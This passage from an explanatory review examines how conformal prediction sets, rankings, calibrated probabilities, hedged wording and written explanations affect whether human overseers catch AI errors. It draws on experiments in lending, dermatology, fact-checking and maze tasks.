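The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 1,000 new images show 900 moles and 100 melanomas, and the sets contain the truth for 756 of the moles and 44 of the melanomas, they meet the 80% target but omit more than half of the cancers. For the same reason, a doctor looking at image B can't conclude that it has an 80% chance of being a mole or a melanoma. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes make this mistake and call the guarantee "personalized". No method can guarantee coverage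 for each case without assumptions about the data. Some variants guarantee it approximately within groups that the designer names in advance, but they need more held-out cases.

### Lists of varying length

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers that get longer when the model is less certain. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a highlighted name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers set both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often and told participants how often that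 was. They did not show probabilities or how the model ranked the answers.

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-item lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% compared with 55.4%. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and helped most when they contained only one. A one-answer set gives a verdict and signals confidence in it, so some of the benefit came from cases where people had no list to choose from. With slightly longer emotion sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The experiment can't separate the benefit of shorter lists from the benefit of knowing which cases are hard for the model.

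The results are less encouraging for catching errors. On the emotion and name tasks, the model's first choice alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On the object task, people beat the model overall, but on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people who saw the sets tended to be less accurate than people without help.

Participants also chose from the conformal sets about as often as the sets were supposed to contain the right answer. In the object task, they did so 95% of the time, and the stated coverage was 94%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the sets' varying length may have shown people when to trust them. But the similar percentages don't establish that people chose outside the sets when the right answer was missing.

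### Several ways to read the same set

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined, because the set doesn't show which of its members is likelier. For image B, for example, the set is mole and melanoma, but a doctor might privately have put the chances at 50% for a mole, 10% for melanoma and 40% for a benign keratosis.

The doctor might use the set to check that judgment, dividing the guaranteed 80% between the two listed diagnoses in proportion to the original estimates. That gives melanoma a 13% chance and leaves 20% for the unlisted keratosis, but the doctor would be wrong to treat a guarantee that holds on average as a fact about this image. Another doctor might rule out keratosis and split the probability evenly between the listed diagnoses, which gives melanoma 50%. A very cautious doctor would plan for the worst diagnosis on the list and order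 a biopsy whatever the odds. Hullman and colleagues describe all three strategies, among others, and a designer who shows only the set can't know which one the doctor will follow.

The right length for a list depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is listed and a random picker who chooses from the list by chance. If a list of two answers included the right one 80% of the time, the expert would be right 80% of the time and the random picker 40%. A list of six that included it 95% of the time would raise the expert's accuracy to 95% but lower the random picker's to about 16%.

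People can choose the wrong label even when the right one is on the list they are shown. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Some had no AI, and others saw the model's top answer, its top ten or a conformal set. When people mislabelled an ordinary photograph, the right label had been in their conformal set 60% of the time, or in their top-ten list 80% of the time. A designer who counts only how often the list contains the right label will overestimate how many errors people catch with it.

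### Restricting the choice to the list

One response is to let people choose only from the shortlist. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed this, so that people would no longer have to judge when to trust the system, and tested it in simulations. The designer instead chooses the trade-off between shorter lists, which make the choice easier, and longer ones, which omit the correct answer less often.

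Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested prediction sets with 2,751 people, who sorted blurry images into 16 everyday categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. In one version, participants had to pick from the prediction set. In the other, they could also choose "Other" and give a category that wasn't listed. Those who had to pick from the set were more accurate across the whole range of settings worth using.

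The researchers explain this with a count from the version with "Other", where people got fewer images right when the set lacked the correct category than they got wrong when the set contained it. This doesn't fully explain the result, because in some of those errors people must have chosen a wrong category from the list, which restricting them to the list would not prevent. But the count does show that allowing answers outside the list added few correct ones.

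An overseer who must choose from the AI's list can correct its first choice if the right answer appears lower down, but the catch rate is zero when the list omits the right answer. The participants in this experiment had little to lose from this restriction, because they saw the same images as a more accurate classifier. An overseer with evidence the AI lacks, like the loan officer who phoned the applicant's employer, could lose much more.

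Restricting people's options need not reduce them to copying the AI, though. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-containment game in which an AI agent narrowed the moves available to some of them. Limiting these players' options produced complementarity. They did about 30% better than people playing alone and more than 2% better than the AI agent, even though the agent was far better at the game than unaided players.

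### When the right answer is missing

Zhang and colleagues' experiment also shows what happens when people can choose an answer outside a list that omits the correct one. The researchers distorted some photographs with blur, frost or snow, which made the model much less reliable. The table covers the distorted photographs that were hardest for the model, split into those with relatively short conformal sets and those with relatively long ones, with only ten photographs in each group.

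| Display | Shorter sets: truth shown | Shorter sets: people correct | Longer sets: truth shown | Longer sets: people correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

A list of ten possible labels helped people label photographs when it included the correct label for 60% of them. When it included the correct label for only 20%, people did far worse with the list than without any AI, even though they could search all 1,000 labels for a better answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too heavily on the list.

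On the same photographs, a single answer that was nearly always wrong did less damage than a list of ten. People may look elsewhere when a single label is obviously wrong, but assume that a list of ten plausible labels includes the right one. This fits their own accounts, in which about 60% of those who saw one answer described searching the tree of labels for a better match, compared with fewer than 30% of those who saw a list.

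The conformal sets didn't cause the same damage because they grew longer. The longer half averaged 91 labels, and people who had them did about as well as people with no AI. The distortion also broke the condition that the coverage guarantee depends on, so a different kind of change to the images might have made the sets omit the correct label more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it may be better to withhold the predictions on images like these. Designers can at least use a very long set as a sign of such a case.

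Long lists can lower people's accuracy even when they always include the right answer. On distorted photographs that were easy for the model, all three AI displays always included the right label. People were correct 89.6% of the time with one answer, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with a conformal set. The conformal sets lacked the probabilities shown in the other displays, which may explain part of the difference.

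### Rankings of people

A ranking of job candidates shows every candidate and influences the choice through their order. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020), 1,079 people acted as employers choosing workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. For each of three jobs, participants saw ten candidates on a single page and picked four in order of preference. In the main version, seven of the candidates were men and three were women, and the site's own ranking put most of the women in the bottom half. Some participants saw that ranking, others saw a random order, and others saw a ranking from an algorithm that moved women up. The table gives the percentage of first choices that went to women.

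| Order of the list | Moving help | Event staffing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's ranking | 10.3% | 15.6% | 20.7% |
| Random | 22.0% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Women moved up | 27.7% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

Participants chose from the same sets of candidates under each order, so reordering a page they could see in full was enough to change whom they preferred. When the researchers swapped the genders, moving the men up raised the men's share of first choices too. The order had less effect on the four picks as a whole than on first choices. For moving help, women received 23.3% of the picks under the site's ranking and 28.5% when the algorithm moved them up. The researchers' statistical model implies that, for candidates with the same record, ranking about three places lower halves the odds of being the first choice but cuts the odds of being among the four by only a fifth.

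Following the order may have been reasonable, because the researchers had told participants that the ranking algorithm analysed full résumés, which participants could not see. There was also no correct choice of worker, so the experiment cannot measure how often participants caught errors. But participants who saw a random order had received the same description, and nothing on the page showed that the order was random.

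A more accurate ranking can also give people good reason to look less far down it. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, analyse an employer who has a noisy ranking of candidates and knows whether each one already has a job. In their main model, one candidate is outstanding and the rest are alike. As the ranking improves, the employer's best strategy is to search no further down the list than before, and often less far, for someone with the preferred employment status. The employer's own knowledge therefore has less influence on the choice, even when the ranking is wrong. An organisation that wants its recruiters to judge candidates for themselves can shuffle those with nearly equal scores and check whether the recruiters' choices change with the order.

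## Calibrated probabilities and stated uncertainty

A lender can check whether a system's probabilities are calibrated by comparing them with what borrowers later do. Perfect calibration means that, for every number p the system can display:

P(the event happens | the system displays p) = p

The event can also be that the system's own verdict is right, in which case researchers call the number the system's confidence.

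The raw outputs of neural networks often fail this test. Hullman and colleagues explain that the network's last step scales its outputs to lie between 0 and 1, but nothing in that step makes them match real frequencies. Developers can correct the numbers using cases with known answers. For their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues started with how likely GPT-4o was to answer "true" rather than "false" about each statement. They sorted these raw scores into 200 bins, then replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. A probability made this way reflects how often similar past cases turned out to be true, so it can mislead when new cases differ from the old ones.

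### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort verdicts into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

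Suppose three systems give identical verdicts on 200 loan applications. They are right on 90 of the 100 easy applications and 60 of the 100 hard ones, but they state different levels of confidence.

| System | Confidence on easy cases | Confidence on hard cases | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.165 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |
| C | 99% | 80% | 0.145 | 0.189 |

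System B is perfectly calibrated, because 150 of its 200 verdicts are right, but its confidence doesn't help the loan officer find the errors. The Brier score penalises B for this, but the calibration error doesn't. System C separates easy cases from hard ones as well as A does, but its stated confidence is too high for both.

Even system A only shows how often it errs at each level of confidence, not which verdicts are wrong. Forty of its 50 errors are among the hard cases, where they have the same 60% confidence as the 60 correct verdicts. An officer who rejected all 100 would catch 40 errors but wrongly override 60 correct verdicts. If all mistakes are equally serious, an officer with no other information should accept every verdict. The confidence figure can point the officer to the hard cases, but the officer needs other evidence to tell which of those verdicts are wrong.

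### Combining a probability with other evidence

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine the two. It is simplest in odds, where 80% is 4 to 1:

final odds = odds from the AI's probability × (chance of seeing the officer's evidence if she will repay ÷ chance of seeing it if she will default)

Suppose the AI gives a loan applicant an 80% chance of repaying. The loan officer phones her employer and learns that the firm is cutting jobs, which is three times as common among people who default as among people who repay. The AI's odds are 4 to 1 for repayment and the officer's evidence is 3 to 1 against, so the final odds are 4 to 3, or about 57%. If wrongly approving a loan costs as much as wrongly refusing one, the officer should still approve it. Refusal would be justified only if the evidence against repayment were stronger than 4 to 1.

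When the starting odds aren't even, the officer has to avoid counting them twice. If two-thirds of applicants repay, the starting odds are 2 to 1, so an officer who independently puts this applicant at 75%, or 3 to 1, has evidence of only 1.5 to 1 in her favour. Combining that with the AI's 4 to 1 gives 6 to 1, or 86%. Multiplying the AI's 4 to 1 by the officer's full 3 to 1 would count the starting odds twice and give 92%, which is too high.

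The calculation also assumes that the officer's evidence is independent of the AI's. If the officer's doubts come from a credit score that the AI has already used, the right estimate is still 80%. The officer must also give each source its proper weight. Ignoring the news about job cuts leaves the estimate at 80%, and treating it as 9 to 1 against lowers the estimate to 31%. Finally, the officer has to make the phone call, which may seem unnecessary when the screen already shows a high probability.

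### Why confidence scores often fail to improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which people and the AI had the same evidence. The 72 participants predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and then chose whether to keep their prediction or use the AI's. Some were shown how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

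With the message, participants chose the AI's prediction more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, whereas without it they chose the prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. The message had this effect even among participants who had to decide before seeing the AI's prediction. But it did not make participants' final answers more accurate.

People working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and both struggled with the same cases. People's own judgment was no better than the AI's when its confidence was low, and they mostly agreed with it already when its confidence was high. Half of the participants were told that the AI had not used marital status, which they could see, but this made no clear difference either. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed small effects.

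Low AI confidence can also lead people to reject right answers. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed decisions by 242 people on loans and job applications. When the AI was right, the odds that people decided correctly were nearly three times as high if its confidence was high as if it was low. Among people who saw a summary of the model's general rules, the estimates imply that they decided correctly about 73% of the time when the AI's confidence was high and 49% when it was low.

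Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers had independent evidence from the web, yet they did worse than the AI alone on the cases where it was confident. To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the fact-checkers gave to the AI's odds and to their own. If the two are independent, both weights should be 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI's odds 0.8 and their own 1.6. In an earlier study, radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87.

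In this kind of model, each weight is an exponent on the odds. With the fact-checkers' weights, the odds in the loan example are 4^0.8 ÷ 3^1.6, or about 0.52 to 1, which is a probability of 34% instead of the ideal 57%. The radiologists' weights give 36%. Both groups would wrongly refuse the loan, the fact-checkers because they overrated their own evidence and the radiologists because they underrated the AI's. Telling people to trust the AI more would therefore address the radiologists' problem but not the fact-checkers'. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1.

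Reduced effort mattered less. Showing people the AI's probability lowered measures of effort, such as time spent and use of outside sources, by about 9% to 11%, but the researchers estimate that this barely changed the overall quality of people's own evidence. The exception was statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true. For these, people's own evidence would have led them to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

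People who underreact to a probability might do better if the system exaggerated it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which overstating the AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. But exaggeration also makes the AI's wrong verdicts look more certain, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade as people learn the numbers are inflated.

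In their own experiment, the best policy let the AI decide the cases where its probability was far from 50% and left the rest to people. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 72.3% when people saw the probability on every case and made every decision. The advantage may grow as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. The researchers predict that people who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves would reach only 83.0%, assuming they responded as they had to GPT-4o's probabilities. The model's true accuracy is probably higher, since 12 of 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

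Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the catch rate directly on two tasks, with 20 people for each display. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. In visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer caught 37.5% of its errors, while those who saw a language model's written explanation caught 16.2%. However, these two groups saw answers from different models, and the differences in catch rate among the four AI displays fell just short of statistical significance.

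Probabilities did less well on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Caught errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When people saw the probabilities, they caught more wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone, but they also rejected more right ones. If this difference is real, the probabilities made people more willing to override the AI but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was also a hard test for probabilities, because the questions were chosen by whether the AI got them right, which can break the link between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

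### Aligning the AI's confidence with the overseer's

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can leave a sensible overseer unable to make the best decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for overseers who follow a natural rule: if they would approve someone at one level of AI confidence, they would also approve at a higher level, as long as their own confidence is no lower.

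A hypothetical lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, so it should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. An AI gives 200 applicants a 50% chance of repaying and another 200 a 75% chance. Before seeing these figures, a loan officer is either doubtful or optimistic about each applicant. The table shows how many would repay.

| AI's probability | Officer doubtful | Officer optimistic |
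|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 of 120 (23%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| 75% | 74 of 100 (74%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 200 applicants it rated at 50% repay, as do 150 of the 200 it rated at 75%. The officer's opinion is informative too, because applicants the officer is optimistic about repay more often. But optimism means different things in the two rows. At 50%, the officer might be optimistic because of a signed job offer that isn't in the AI's data, while at 75%, the optimism might come mostly from the same good credit score that the AI used.

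The most profitable policy is to approve only the 80 applicants at the top right, which earns $40,000. An officer who follows the natural rule can't approve them without also approving the 100 below them, who have a higher AI probability but make the officer equally optimistic. Approving that second group loses $20,000, which halves the profit.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the true chance of the event never falls when both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same:

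P(event | person's confidence h, AI's confidence b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The example violates this condition by 14 percentage points, the drop from 90% to 76%. When the condition holds everywhere, at least one policy that follows the natural rule is optimal.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. An optimistic officer would then see 90% or 76% instead of 50% or 75%. This requires the officer to record an opinion before seeing the AI's estimate, and it requires enough past cases to calculate a reliable probability for each combination of the two. The new probability already includes the officer's opinion, so an officer who adjusts it for the same reasons will count them twice.

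*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with a card game. Each of the 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. In the three main groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated by design, but the researchers varied its alignment with people's confidence by changing which cards people saw.

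When people first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the likelier one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Yet the AI's measured calibration error was smallest in the least aligned group. Correcting the AI's probabilities for that group through multicalibration raised the switching rate by only about 2 points.

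The 15-point difference is imperfect evidence for the theory. Changing the cards also changed how people's own evidence misled them, although the researchers compared only cases with the same kind of first guess. In addition, the best policy that followed the natural rule would have scored almost the same in every group. Alignment may therefore have made a good policy easier to find without much changing how well the best one scored.

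*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) explains why alignment could make the right decisions easier to learn. If a person has four levels of confidence and the AI has 12, there are 48 combinations, and without alignment the person may have to learn the right decision for each. With perfect alignment, they only have to learn the level of AI confidence at which to switch decisions for each of their own four levels. The proof concerns an ideal learner that finds out the right answer after every case, and a lender does not find out after every case.

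### Learning to correct a miscalibrated AI

People can learn to correct for an AI's overstated confidence when feedback is fast and complete. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a display of moving dots. The two colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants were told after each of 50 trials whether their judgement was right.

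| AI's confidence | Accuracy on first ten trials | Accuracy on last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. In the reversed condition, where high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants never learned to use the signal well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. People seem able to learn that an AI's "90%" really means "70%", but many struggle to learn that high confidence means the answer is probably wrong.

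The task made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy could have judged 97% of its answers correctly, and participants had no other evidence to weigh. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to see a default, and by then the lender may have updated the system.

### Uncertainty in words

Chatbots usually express confidence through their wording, which people have to interpret. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with various phrases. They would rely on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Wording therefore strongly affects reliance, but it is a poor way to convey degrees of confidence, because few developers would expect "pretty sure" and "pretty confident"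 to differ by 32 percentage points.

Hedging can reduce over-reliance. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers expressed uncertainty, particularly in the first person, people followed fewer wrong answers and were more accurate. Microsoft uses the study in its design guidance and suggests phrases such as "I am not entirely certain that…". It also warns that efforts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and says developers should test them with actual users.

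A hedge helps overseers find errors only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A model that begins every answer with "I'm not sure" may make overseers more cautious, but it gives them no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

Language models often contain better information about their own reliability than their wording conveys. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared a model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, with people's estimates of how likely its answer was to be right. The 301 participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence. Many questions were too specialised for most participants to answer alone, so they had to rely largely on the explanation to judge the answer.

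People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers call the difference between people's confidence and the model's the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, meaning that people's judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

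The researchers then had the models write explanations worded with low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, so the size of the gaps may be different for current models. But if a model's internal confidence is informative, a developer can still use it to choose the hedge instead of leaving the wording to the model's usual style.

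### Confident errors

Calibrated confidence scores don't show which of a system's high-confidence answers are wrong. For example, a calibrated system might process 10,000 loan applications, with 98% confidence on 8,000 and 70% on the other 2,000. It would make 160 errors in the first group and 600 in the second. Officers who check only the second group can catch at most 600 of the 760 errors.

The system can't distinguish its 160 errors at 98% confidence from the 7,840 right verdicts at the same confidence. If the developer could find a pattern that separated them, the system could give those cases a lower confidence. Better calibration doesn't solve this problem, and overconfidence makes it worse by moving errors that the system could have flagged into the group that nobody checks.

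An officer needs evidence stronger than 49 to 1 to justify overriding a verdict with 98% confidence. Such evidence can exist, for instance if the file contains records of another person with the same name. But the officer has to look for it, and Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers spent the least time on the statements where the AI's confidence was highest. The experiments on confidence provide little evidence about how often people catch high-confidence errors. Cau and Spano's test of over-reliance used only wrong verdicts with low confidence. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the AI's errors rarely came with its highest confidence, except in the reversed condition, where high confidence was a sign of error.

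Hullman and colleagues point out that a decision can be right given the available information and still turn out badly. An officer who approves a loan at 98% confidence and sees it default may have done nothing wrong. But if the lender relies on officers to stop such confident errors, it has to give them time to check some high-confidence cases and access to information the AI did not use.

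## Explanations and reasoning traces

An explanation, unlike a confidence figure, might show a loan officer what to check. If the system declines an applicant and gives her credit score as the main reason, an officer who knows that the score reflects an old dispute with a phone company has grounds to override the decision.

Explanations come in several forms. Feature highlights mark the parts of a case that most influenced the model's verdict, such as words in a text, regions of an image or facts on an application. A written rationale is a paragraph of reasons for the verdict. A reasoning trace is the steps a language model writes out while working toward its answer.

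### What each form contains

For facts on an application, a common way to produce highlights is SHAP, a method that uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 20% chance of default. For one applicant, it would predict 16% from her income alone, 36% from her credit score alone and 34% from both. SHAP averages what each fact adds over the possible orders in which the facts could arrive:

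credit score: ½ × [(36 − 20) + (34 − 16)] = +17 points

income: ½ × [(16 − 20) + (34 − 36)] = −3 points

Together these make up the 14-point difference between this applicant and the average. The sums describe the model's prediction exactly, but they would do so even if the prediction were wrong.

A written rationale is closer to what a colleague would offer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an account of why the answer is correct, which need not match how the model reached it. The rationale can also come from a different model. In the experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a neural network diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote reasons for whatever diagnosis the network had given.

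A reader can check a reasoning trace one step at a time. If the trace is a strict derivation, as in a maths problem, a wrong answer means that at least one step is wrong, so someone who checks every step properly will find the error. Most decisions that people oversee aren't strict derivations. A loan officer could agree with every sentence about an applicant's income, debts and job, and the AI's verdict could still be wrong because it gave one of these factors too much weight.

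### What has to happen for an explanation to expose an error

Suppose the AI's verdict is wrong. For the explanation to lead to a catch, it has to contain some sign of the flaw, the overseer has to read that part, the overseer has to recognise it as a flaw, and the overseer then has to change the answer. Each of these depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply:

chance of a catch through the explanation = chance that the flaw shows × chance of reading it × chance of recognising it × chance of acting on it

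If each chance were 80%, the explanation would expose only 41% of the errors. It can also do harm, because reasons make a verdict more convincing whether or not it is right. An explanation raises the catch rate only if it exposes more errors than it leads people to accept.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without the AI, which was right on 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the diagnosis, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read GPT-4V's rationale. The table shows how much the AI's help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

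| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People shown the rationale were the most accurate overall but the worst at catching the AI's errors. The rationale led to higher accuracy than the diagnosis alone because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, this advantage would disappear once the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

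Here the trouble began with the explanation itself, which often had no visible flaw. GPT-4V tended to cite real warning signs of melanoma that were only partly present or hard to make out, and it seldom invented a symptom. In one case, the network had called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's rationale was that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign, but a layperson has no way of knowing how much of it a harmless mole can have.

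Poor written explanations could still sway people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, people agreed with it more after reading poorly rated rationales than after seeing poorly rated heat maps or similar images. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the study from the university where some of the researchers work, adds that non-experts found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

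Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether the lungs or the skin contains a higher percentage of water. Their 308 participants saw answers from a fictitious language model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The figures below are for answers without links to sources.

| | Right answer, no explanation | Right answer, explained | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explained |
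|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Rating of the justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

When Theta gave reasons, people caught 17.2% of its wrong answers, down from 21.8% without reasons. They became less willing to override its answers, right or wrong, as the signal detection criterion rose from 0.61 to 0.86. Sensitivity, which measures how well people told wrong answers from right ones, rose slightly from −0.33 to −0.17 because they rejected fewer right answers. It was below zero because the researchers had picked questions on which intuition misleads.

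People rated the reasons for wrong answers as highly as the reasons for right ones, so they weren't recognising the flaws. They also became less interested in asking further questions, by almost the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. An overseer may therefore accept an answer with an explanation that they would have questioned without one.

Some participants may not have read the explanations closely. An explanation added about ten seconds to the time they spent on a wrong answer and about two seconds on a right one. A hundred words take roughly 25 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so participants seem either to have skimmed the explanations or to have read them instead of thinking about the question.

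### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a plain contradiction, while none of the explanations for right answers did. In one of the three, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

People caught 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 16.7% when it was consistent, and 26.8% when there was no explanation. (These rates combine answers with and without links to sources.) People clearly did better with a contradictory explanation than with a consistent one, but only slightly better than with none, and they still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Since only a quarter of the wrong answers came with a contradiction, the explanations reduced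 the number of errors people caught overall.

The contradictions arose when ChatGPT wrote the answers, and Kim and colleagues did not plant them, so the three questions affected may also have differed in other ways, such as how easy they were. The texts were short and needed no special knowledge, and the researchers expect people to miss more contradictions in long or technical texts.

### The cost of checking

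Perhaps people skim because careful reading isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overseers weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't make checking much easier. Reading a rationale for the answer to a comprehension question, for instance, takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

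An experiment tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice of exit, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, a flaw that anyone could recognise without special knowledge.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which had 50 squares to a side, but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones. It let people trace a single route instead of searching the whole maze. People who saw only the AI's choice accepted more wrong exits on medium mazes than on small ones, as one would expect if they gave up checking when it became hard work.

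Another group got the path in words ("left, up, right, up"). These directions held the same information as the highlighted line, but people who read them over-relied as much as people with no explanation. So the format affected whether people rejected wrong answers, even when the content was the same. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited this group after the first experiment instead of randomly assigning people to the two formats, which weakens the comparison.

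The researchers then made the flaw as obvious as they could by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that overseers do act once they know a verdict is wrong, and that explanations usually fail before overseers know this. Overseers who reject the wrong exit still have to find the right one among the remaining three.

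In a test with 114 people on the large mazes, over-reliance was also lower when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right exit, a check is worth an average of 10 cents with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. Loan officers who are paid by the number of files they close similarly have little financial incentive to check.

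### Whether the answer can be verified

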